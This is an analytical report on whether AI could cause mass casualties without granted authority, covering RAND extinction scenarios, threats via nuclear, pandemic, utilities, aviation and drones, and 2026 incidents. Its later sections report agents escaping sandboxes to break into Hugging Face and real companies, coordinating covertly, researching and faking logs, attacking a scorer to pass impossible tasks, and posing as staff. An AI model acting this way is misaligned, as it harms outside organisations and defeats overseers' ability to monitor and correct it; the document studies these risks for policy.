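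The next barrier is suppliers' screening of orders, which Kapoor and Narayanan also favour. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the customer and the order, which lowers p for everyone who has to buy from them. Biosecurity experts gave tempered praise to new US rules on such orders, according to a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security News Wire. Gounder still sees gaps in DNA screening, and she objects that no law required Anthropic to block its five cases.

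The last barrier is public health, which limits the deaths once an attack has begun. War on the Rocks argues that AI can alter existing viruses but can't invent new ones from nothing, so it calls the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defence. That limit on AI may not last long. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) discusses an experiment in which AI designed new viruses, although these infect bacteria, not people. RAND therefore wants several layers of defence, which Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* lists as limits on access, screening of ingredients, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response.

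Disease surveillance and rapid vaccine production would also save lives in a natural outbreak, so a government can justify paying for them without settling how large r is. They do nothing against a chemical weapon, so the checks on models and suppliers matter more for that part of the risk.

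## Which kinds of mass death require control of physical systems

An AI system can't kill thousands of people with text alone. A missile has to fly, a disease has to spread or a city has to lose its water, and somebody already owns or guards the means of causing each of these. How much harm an AI could do without being granted authority therefore depends partly on who controls those means today.

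*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, May 2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examines the physical requirements of one threat at a time. The three researchers tried to refute their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they held this hypothesis because humans seemed too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for AI to wipe out with any tools it might have. A single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would be much weaker evidence for it, because they might have missed one.

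The study examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. It counted only complete extinction, so a collapse of civilisation that left a few thousand survivors would have supported its hypothesis.

### Three attempts to kill everyone

The team ruled out nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, some people would probably survive. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. An AI would also need human help to launch them all. *World nuclear forces*, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, of which armed forces had deployed about 4,012. Even if an AI controlled every launcher, only about a third of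 the warheads would be ready to use, and people would have to fetch the rest from storage.

Disease came closer. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought engineered diseases could probably kill an even larger share. But some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and an AI would have to reach and kill them too. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

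The third threat was deliberate heating of the planet. Industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans, whereas people could survive ordinary carbon emissions by moving towards the poles. Vermeer points out that this is less than the mass of plastic people produce every year. But the plastics industry fills factories all over the world and nobody could hide it. An AI would have to run something similar in secret while international monitors measured the air.

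The team called this last scenario a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, but found it unclear what AI would contribute. The report's results are therefore more mixed than its sceptical reputation suggests. One threat falls short of extinction, one remains open, and one could physically cause it but has no obvious role for AI.

From the three cases, the team drew four things an AI would need:

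1. the aim of causing extinction;
2. control of the key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it have died.

An AI that lacked any one of the four would fail, so a fault tree would join them with an AND gate. Vermeer nevertheless thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The report also warns against treating each threat separately, because an attacker who combined several would need less from each, and a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

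### What remains at a million deaths

Now suppose the threshold is a million deaths, or about one person in 8,000. That is still far more than the few thousand deaths that count as mass casualties here.

The first requirement, intent, does not apply to mass death short of extinction. Vermeer says none of his extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but a nuclear war started by a false alarm could kill a million people without any person or machine intending it. In a 2023 article in the magazine Noema, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely, but accepted that AI could accidentally kill millions. They think a flawed and not very intelligent system is more likely to do this than a superintelligent one. Their example is the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which follows a fixed list of conditions for setting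 off its bombs.

The fourth requirement doesn't apply to a million deaths either. The RAND team expected that the infrastructure AI runs on would almost certainly shut down if a pandemic killed enough people, but a million deaths would leave nearly everyone who maintains it alive. Richards and colleagues compare AI's dependence on humans to our dependence on plants for oxygen, and they expect a superintelligence to notice this and keep us alive. A fully automated economy would remove that reason to keep us alive. But they think such an economy is a long way off, partly because robotics advances much more slowly than software, and they think each major step towards it gives people a chance to intervene.

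People may not use those chances, because competition gives companies a reason to automate the next step anyway. Dependence on people also does not restrain a system that fails to think that far ahead, or one that destroys itself along with its victims.

The third requirement, the ability to deceive people or overcome their resistance, is easier to meet for a missile launch. A launch takes well under an hour, and an AI that already has authority over the launcher doesn't have to deceive anyone. To heat the planet, by contrast, an AI would have to deceive monitors for years, and to kill the last surviving humans, it would have to keep working against people who knew what it was doing.

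Only the second requirement, control of physical systems, holds in full, and someone other than the AI can meet it. Somebody has to control the missile, the pathogen or the waterworks, but that could be a terrorist who asks an AI for advice or a general who believes an AI's false warning. The RAND finding that an AI would need control of physical systems is therefore correct in that someone must have that control, but it can mislead readers into thinking the AI itself must have it.

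Vermeer's advice suits the lower bar fairly well. He opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits, but he wants fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. These measures leave less to control, so they work whether an AI is given authority, takes it or only advises someone. They do little about power grids or aircraft, which people won't give up.

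### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, thinks the RAND team should have tested whether an AI could take control of humanity, which would be far easier than killing everyone directly. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. When German bombers destroyed much of Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. On this view, an AI that gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any method and at any pace.

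The objection succeeds against the fourth requirement, because an AI in command could order people to build the automated economy first and dispense with them later. It is weaker against the second. The deaths in Rotterdam persuaded the Dutch to surrender because the attacking army was already in their country and could bomb other cities the next day. An AI would also need a threat that people believed and some way to enforce its orders, so it would have to control physical systems, or people with weapons, before anyone surrendered.

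It would also need abilities that current systems lack. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Several of these abilities are close to the RAND team's second and third requirements, so the two sides could largely agree on what to watch for. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, which makes it harder to treat the whole list as remote.

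The Observatory also complains that nothing would confine an advanced AI to the three threats the RAND team chose. That is true and limits what the report can establish, but an unspecified method can't be assessed. The Observatory's more useful complaint is that the RAND team assumed an AI would need capable robots to spread a disease, when it could hire people to do it or trick them into it. The passages that The Sociable quotes do allow for human assistance. Still, the Observatory is right that hired help is available now and good robots mostly aren't, and an AI that wanted a million deaths could find enough people to hire.

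The RAND team took seriously the possibility that AI could cause nuclear weapons to be used, either by deceiving the people who can order a launch or by taking unauthorised control of the weapons. It set these routes aside as extinction threats only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, which does not rule them out as ways to kill a million people.

### Five threats compared

The table compares five ways a million people might die. The last column distinguishes authority that humans grant the AI from access nobody granted it and from human helpers, including people the AI has deceived and people who use it as a tool.

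| Threat | What must be controlled | Who controls it now | What an AI would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | A few warheads, or the information leaders act on | Nine governments | A grant, ungranted access, or deceived leaders |
| Pandemic | A dangerous pathogen and the means to release it | Laboratories, suppliers, some states | Human helpers; no grant |
| Attacks on power and water | Many utilities' control systems, for weeks | Separate utilities and grid operators | Ungranted access to many systems, or many grants |
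| Aviation | Thousands of aircraft at once | Pilots, airlines, national air traffic services | Grants or access across many organisations |
| Armed drones or robots | Very large numbers of machines | Armed forces, private owners, manufacturers | A grant from an army, access through shared software, or a human buyer |

Nuclear weapons need the fewest machines, since a handful of warheads on large cities could kill a million people. SIPRI estimates that states keep 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert. The RAND team identified three routes to their use. A government could put AI into the decision chain, which would grant it authority. An AI could get into the systems without permission. Or it could mislead the people in charge with slanted political messages or false technical data, which would require no authority. The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* reports that states currently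 seem to limit AI to support work such as maintenance and monitoring, and don't let it choose targets or launch weapons. Governments are therefore still withholding the authority that would matter most. Monitoring still carries risk, though, because leaders rely on it to know whether an attack is under way.

In most of these cases, the number of deaths depends on how much the attacker controls, but a disease spreads by itself. *Arma care ar putea distruge omenirea*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's account of a Telegraph article, describes a fictional exercise linked to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to prevent mass-casualty attacks. In the exercise, a small group releases a pathogen that infects more than 850 million people and kills 60 million. The designers chose those numbers, so they illustrate what such an event could look like but are not evidence of how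 likely it is. Sixty million deaths would be sixty times the threshold used here, though more than 99% of humanity would survive. No step in such an attack requires anyone to give an AI authority. The hard part for the attackers is making the pathogen, and the beginners in the laboratory trial described above struggled with much simpler work.

An attack on power and water would have to last a long time to kill a million people. If a blackout hit 100 million people, one in every hundred would have to die, and a few days without electricity would not do that. Weeks without clean water, heating and hospitals might. An attacker would therefore have to keep control of many separate systems while engineers tried to restart them, by hand if necessary. The engineers' ability to do this is a good defence as long as there are enough of them. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues,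 2025) warns that if robots have taken over much of the maintenance, there may be too few trained people to restore services without them.

Mass killing with small armed drones requires large numbers of them. An expert interviewed by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, calls small autonomous weapons the most dangerous kind because terrorists could buy them by the million and select victims by age, sex, religion or ethnic group. In such an attack, the buyer supplies the aim, the money and the authority. If each drone can kill one person and half of them fail, killing a million people would take two million drones. That would be a huge purchase for a secret group but possible for a state. Killing a few thousand people would take only a few thousand drones.

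Civilian robots might make the purchase unnecessary. Vermeer and colleagues worry that millions of cars, drones and household machines could soon be "a software update away" from serving an attacker. If the machines all run the same software, whoever controls the updates can control every one of them at once, even if they have different owners. The researchers suggest that an individual with such tools could cause one mass-casualty event, an organised group could cause several, and a hostile state could wage general war. In their most detailed example, an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach puts the million people who live or work nearby at direct risk, though most of them would presumably survive. The scenario assumes human-level AI and robots far more capable than those most people own today.

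Because a few large manufacturers could come to hold that power, Vermeer and colleagues want robots designed for narrow jobs, with mandatory security standards and a ban on the riskiest combinations of abilities. They admit that almost any broad restriction would have an economic cost. General-purpose robots sell because they can do many things, but that versatility also makes losing control of them dangerous.

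### Thierry's 22,000 aircraft

Thierry's figures for aviation can be checked with a calculator. He wrote in The Conversation that some 22,000 planes are normally in the air at once, so crashing them all could kill several million people. If "several" means at least three, each plane would have to carry an average of

3,000,000 / 22,000 ≈ 136 people

Thierry's estimate of "several million" deaths would be reasonable if every plane were a well-filled airliner. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people (The Washington Times, 2025), an average of 173 per aircraft. At that rate, 22,000 crashes would kill about 3.8 million people. But some planes carry freight or a few business travellers. If only half were airliners as full as those two, and the others were nearly empty, the toll would be about 1.9 million, not counting people on the ground. "Several million"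 is therefore near the top of the plausible range, though the true figure could well exceed a million.

It is harder to see how anything could crash them all. Shutting down air traffic control worldwide, which Thierry mentions, wouldn't make planes fall. Pilots would still be flying them, could talk to one another by radio and would have fuel to reach an airport. There might be collisions, but nothing close to 22,000 crashes. To bring down the planes, an AI would have to override their pilots, and aircraft from different makers don't share one set of controls. Air traffic control is also divided among many national services. No single system controls every plane, so no one could hand that control to an AI. An AI that tried to take it would have to succeed separately against thousands of aircraft before anyone grounded the rest.

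The Boeing crashes are still a serious warning. In both, software meant to stabilise the plane relied on a single faulty sensor and kept pushing the nose down. The pilots fought it but couldn't save anyone. The designers had allowed the software to act without the pilots' approval, so this is a case of the delegation Thierry fears, with much simpler software than modern AI. Every plane with that system had the same flaw, but a fault that causes crashes one plane at a time gives people a chance to stop it. The two crashes were more than four months apart, and authorities around the world grounded the model after the second.

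If each crash killed 173 people, it would take about 5,800 simultaneous crashes to kill a million, but only 18 to kill 3,000. A single defect in a popular aircraft model can therefore cause mass casualties if something triggers it in many planes on the same day. Killing millions would require control of aircraft to be more concentrated than it is now. That could happen if airlines removed pilots or a few suppliers gained the ability to change flight software remotely across whole fleets, so both changes should be refused.

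### What players lacked in RAND's robot exercise

RAND has also simulated how a government might respond to an attack through physical systems. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. The 50 players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

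They first learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One week later in the story, they heard that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread through computer systems worldwide, and were taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals, and the agents didn't communicate.

At first, the players didn't know whom to respond to. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were behind it, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If an AI had acted by itself, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the second week's response. They wanted a fast way to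 trace an attack, and they wanted the government to be able to analyse AI models quickly, perhaps with help from the companies that build them.

The players also wanted to switch off dangerous machines without switching off everything, but they thought the government was poor at this. It would have to know which systems were in use and get the cooperation of many companies, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots, since an AI that had taken over the software might disable any other kind. Others worried about the security and civil rights problems of giving anyone such a switch, since a device that lets a government stop every robot in the country is a single point of control.

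Other gaps became obvious once the AI had spread. Players in one group pointed out that it had probably compromised the phone and internet networks they would need to coordinate a response. All four groups discussed backups for essential services that might be beyond repair. They also wanted an established back channel to China and some means of attacking the AI. Their ideas for an attack ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which could disable the AI's computers but also the hospitals and power systems that people need to survive. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

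These judgments were about a scenario whose designers had already decided that the agents could spread everywhere, so they are no evidence that real agents could. They are better evidence of how prepared the government was, because the rules told players to assume a world much like the present one. The attack had killed 26 people, far short of mass casualties, and the players were struggling to respond mainly because they didn't know what would come next.

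They did find a few steps worth taking regardless of who had launched the attack: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing plans to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A government could start all of them before deciding whether the greatest danger came from an AI that people had trusted, one that had broken in, or one that somebody was using as a weapon.

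## Whether limits on an AI system's access have held

Players in RAND's exercise had to imagine AI agents reaching systems that nobody had given them access to. In 2026 several organisations reported real cases of this, usually during tests of how well an AI could attack computers. These cases bear on A in the earlier model, the chance that an AI system gains lethal authority nobody granted, because it would first have to get past the limits on its access.

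### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, two models took part in the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The prototype did most of the damage. Each agent had ordinary programming tools and an internal service for installing software, and was supposed to stay in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no route to the internet. OpenAI had left out the safeguards that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do.

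Agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code in 41 places on Hugging Face's live service, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single foothold to control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that mistakes in the test had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to make the automatic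 scorer pass them anyway. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows agents recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task and joining it regardless, which is a very clear violation on the authority reading.

The attack also weakens one doubt about the takeover argument. Karnofsky guessed that coordination would be among the main obstacles for a large number of AI copies. In the attack, more than 50 agents joined the discussion within a few hours of the first message, one agent was soon handing out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the rest. This was an easy case for coordination, because the agents were copies of a few models from one company and had the same problem to solve. Karnofsky was more doubtful about coordination between AIs at different companies.

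To tell whether an agent exceeded its authority, investigators need an accurate log of what it did. METR found that the agents had done extensive research on how to falsify their logs. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents had successfully faked entries, though only on a small scale. METR's own work was also limited, because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

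No barrier at OpenAI stopped the attack. Many of the runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, according to a timeline by Dubach. On 19 July, OpenAI got an alert from a separate intrusion, in which agents had taken administrator control of part of its own research systems. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in the next day, a week after the break-in was over.

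Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken over the internal software service. They shut the service down, fixed the flaws they had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet the next day. People at OpenAI could therefore have ended the tests at any time, and twice they had evidence that something was wrong.

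The harm was to data and machines. The agents took private data and passwords, and Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its systems, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets. During the clean-up, commercial AI providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish Hugging Face's engineers from attackers, so the engineers ran a freely downloadable Chinese model on their own hardware. This slightly supports Kapoor and Narayanan's expectation that defenders will benefit from tools that anyone can use.

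### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs. In three of the incidents it found there, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It disclosed the fourth incident in September and reported that the wider search had found no others as serious.

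All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet. An outside partner had built them, and neither company knew about the connection. The models again ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions.

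In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took login details, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and deleted some records. It acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real but carried on in all four runs. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped on its own. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it found no way to abort its task.

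Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get into its database. The library's automatic security removed the package within an hour. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

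An outside service stopped one attack, a model's own judgment stopped another, and nothing stopped the four runs against the company targeted because of its name. By the end of July, Anthropic had contacted two of the three victims it then knew about, and neither had noticed anything.

At first, Anthropic blamed mainly the faulty setup, since models that had been told they were offline could reasonably mistake real systems for fake ones. By September, Anthropic thought it had accepted the models' account too readily. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model said more often that it might be doing harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. The research model's good behaviour may also have been luck, because it kept attacking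 in most reruns.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. But Opus 4.7, which is older than Mythos 5, did so in only 22%, so newer models do not always behave better. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models, and a model that decided it was in a simulation was correct.

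Part of the reason seems to be Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. Employees found the version without these exercises much more usable, and safety tests showed only a small difference, so the company released that one. It now considers this a mistake. Like the freight companies, but on a smaller scale, Anthropic had to weigh an immediate gain in convenience against a risk that was hard to see.

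### When the internet connection was deliberate

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access without cyber safeguards during testing, and that the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The Institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) also reports the figure of 10 in 122. In one case the model submitted malicious code to a software project, and the project's maintainer rejected it.

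In October, the research company Trajectory Labs asked about 40 agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that supposedly belonged to a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI but did not exist. It told the agents repeatedly never to give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes how they searched Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and confidential grading records, and posed as members of its staff. Epoch noticed and set up a decoy and a channel for the agents to write to its employees. In three hours it logged 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real site. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

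In the other October case, an independent security researcher was testing an AI hacking tool called ARTEX. The tool left its test environment and entered the systems of WorkOS, an American technology company, where it downloaded customers' names, contact details and parts of their sales and support conversations. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) dates the first confirmed access to 25 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy traffic on 30 October, after the mass download had finished. The researcher later came forward and said the breach was an accident and he had deleted the data. WorkOS and an outside forensics firm confirmed that his tool was responsible. Nobody has publicly explained how the tool left its test environment.

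Tasks with no legitimate solution often come up in these cases. OpenAI and Anthropic set such tasks by mistake, and Trajectory Labs did so on purpose. Ordinary employers set them too, usually without noticing. A sales agent given a target it can't reach honestly is in much the same position as an agent given an impossible test, and if its developers trained it to be persistent, it may start looking for dishonest methods.

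### Whether a misconfiguration counts as delegation

A defender of the bottleneck thesis can point out that people contributed something essential to every incident. OpenAI removed the safeguards and gave all its agents a shared service. Anthropic's partner left the connection open. The Institute and Trajectory Labs supplied internet access themselves. Most of the models were also following instructions to attack something. Anthropic says its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also says the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it has studied closely.

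On the authority reading, though, a mistake does not grant permission. If a bank clerk forgets to lock the vault, the bank has not given anyone permission to empty it. Anthropic's incidents are a little harder to classify because the instructions never said which systems were part of the exercise, so investigators have no complete list of permissions to check. But Anthropic could not have authorised an attack on another company, because an agent's authority can't exceed that of the people who delegate to it. By that standard, every successful break-in described here was a violation.

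If the access reading covers only access that someone knowingly gave, it fits some of the cases but not others. The Institute and Trajectory Labs knew that their agents could reach the internet, so a defender can say that the trouble came through a connection that people chose to provide. A defender can't say the same of Anthropic, which thought its models were offline, or of OpenAI, which had allowed its agents only to install software. WorkOS can't be classified until somebody explains how the tool escaped.

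These incidents refute the narrow form of the thesis, that AI systems have only the power people decide to give them. Thierry's own claim is more modest and concerns mass deaths. His defenders have a better reply, that people could easily have prevented most of these incidents by checking the connection, reading the logs as they came in or telling the model which targets were allowed.

That reply is right about a large part of A. People leave some access open by mistake, while a system gains other access by forcing its way through a working barrier. Ordinary care removes the first kind, so humans control much of A in much the same way as they control G. Of the cases here, only OpenAI's clearly involved a forced barrier, because its agents used flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. Even then, staff had two chances to intervene.

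But the value of a precaution depends on how reliably people take it. Two of the leading AI companies, and a partner that builds such tests for a living, went without these precautions for months. A hospital or heating company that deploys agents will probably have fewer security staff than OpenAI. Advice to keep AI away from dangerous systems therefore relies on a level of competence that the most experienced organisations did not show in 2026. Anyone who accepts the thesis should count the cost of reaching that level as part of the policy's cost.

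### Tests of hacking and self-replication

Incidents show that something can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it would succeed. The UK AI Security Institute has measured success rates in a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. An AI model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in a later round. These samples are so small that, if nothing had changed between the rounds, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear more than a third of the time.

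It matters more that any model finished at all, because even a small failure rate at each step compounds over a long chain. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all 32 is p³². A 30% success rate then implies that p is about 96.3%, and a 60% rate implies about 98.4%. A model can therefore double its success rate on the whole attack by cutting its failure rate per step from about 3.7% to 1.6%. At the higher reliability, it would still complete a chain of 100 steps about one time in five. The formula is only a rough guide, since real agents can retry failed steps, but it shows why a system can look harmless on long tasks until shortly before it becomes good at them.

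The Institute has also tested the skills an AI would need to copy itself onto other computers without help. Success rates on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The Institute still thought a model was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where it would have to complete every step in sequence. For example, if self-replication took five separate skills and a model managed each 60% of the time, it would get through all five in about 8% of attempts.

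Self-replication would turn a breach into the scenario Karnofsky fears most, in which one AI gets free and grows on stolen or rented machines. Anthropic reports that none of its models tried to copy itself out in the three incidents it described in July. A system that stays on its developer's computers can still do damage elsewhere, but the developer can switch it off once somebody notices. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work on the prototype's family of models, though it found one more version still running on 29 July.

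### Persuading people to help

A system that can't break into something may be able to get a person to let it in. Such attempts had little reported success in the incidents. The software maintainer turned down the Institute's malicious code, and the agents that posed as Epoch's staff were writing to people who already knew they were agents. But a single refusal is weak evidence. If one maintainer in fifty would accept the code, an agent that approached fifty projects would on average get it into one.

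The most direct evidence on persuasion comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. In the study, AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, because canvassers and debate champions are trained humans and a factor of nearly three is a meaningful difference.

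Their prediction could still be right, because it covers only persuading people to act against their own self-interest. People who give to charity often want to help and may be glad afterwards that somebody asked. An employee who hands over a password, or a laboratory worker who ships something he shouldn't, risks his job or prison and gets nothing he values in return. The experiment shows that AI can be better than experts at persuading people to do something they are half willing to do, but not whether it keeps that advantage when the request is plainly harmful to them. A proper test of that would be hard to run ethically.

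An AI may not often need that kind of persuasion, though. Mythos 5 got its package onto 15 systems without persuading anyone. In Thierry's scenario of a faked missile attack, leaders would only have to believe a false warning.

### From a breached server to mass casualties

None of these accounts reports a death, or an AI in control of a weapon or an industrial plant. The victims lost data and passwords, and their staff spent a lot of time on repairs.

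The agents' access fell short of what causing mass casualties would take, partly because of which machines they reached. Machines that store datasets or sales records can't hurt anybody directly. Water pumps could be used to hurt people, but an intruder in a water company's office network may still have to reach the pumps and overcome engineers who can work the valves by hand. Killing large numbers of people through power and water would also require controlling many utilities for weeks, and Hugging Face ended the agents' access after about two days.

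The record of detecting such attacks in time is poor. OpenAI took 12 days from the agents' first escape to connect them with Hugging Face. WorkOS took five days, and Anthropic's January incident stayed hidden until August. An intruder that went unnoticed for that long could use the time to prepare an attack. It could not rely on the same delay to keep the attack going, because people would notice a city losing its water and engineers would start restoring the supply within hours.

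The agents' aims also limited the harm. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned exercise. This is poor evidence for the part of the takeover argument in which AI systems seek lasting power, but better evidence that an agent fixed on a trivial task could cause serious damage. Mythos 5 did not choose the 15 systems that installed its package, and the research model scanned its 9,000 targets without determining what most of them were for. Either could have hit a hospital. If one hospital's computers failed for a day, a few patients might die. To kill thousands, the same fault would have to spread through systems that many people's lives depend on, and persist there.

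Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get. Whether that is too gloomy depends on two quantities: how many breaches there will be, and how likely each is to reach something deadly. Suppose that each breach has an independent chance c of giving a system lethal authority. After N breaches,

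A = 1 − (1 − c)ᴺ

If c is one in a thousand, ten breaches give an A of about 1%, well below the earlier illustrative G of 20%, so the bottleneck thesis holds. With about 223 breaches, A equals G. With a thousand, A is about 63%, and withholding every grant of authority would still leave most of the risk. All these values are invented, and in practice c would change as models and defences improve.

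We can learn something about N from the 2026 incidents, but very little about c. N is already well above zero and will probably grow as companies run more agents. People who run dangerous machinery can do most about c, for example by keeping the controls of pumps, reactors and weapons off any network that an office computer can reach. This would help whether an agent got into the office network through a mistake, by forcing a barrier or by fooling an employee.

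## Whether a human making the final decision prevents disaster

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report written with the help of AI had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources.

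*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached a false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard report, and the familiar format seems to have made it look like any other. According to two of the sources, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

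One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgment, and a boarding is far less serious than mass casualties. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. Three senators have asked for an investigation, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that nothing the senators released independently establishes what happened.

If CNN's account is right, Thierry's defenders can count the case as a success. The AI only advised, people made every decision, and some of them noticed the error before anyone got hurt. If the chatbot had been able to order the boarding, perhaps nobody would have checked. A critic can answer that a system with no authority still led the military to launch aircraft against a ship from a nuclear-armed country. The analyst and the commanders who first acted on the report all missed the error. The Maritime Executive's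 *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources also said comparable errors had happened before.

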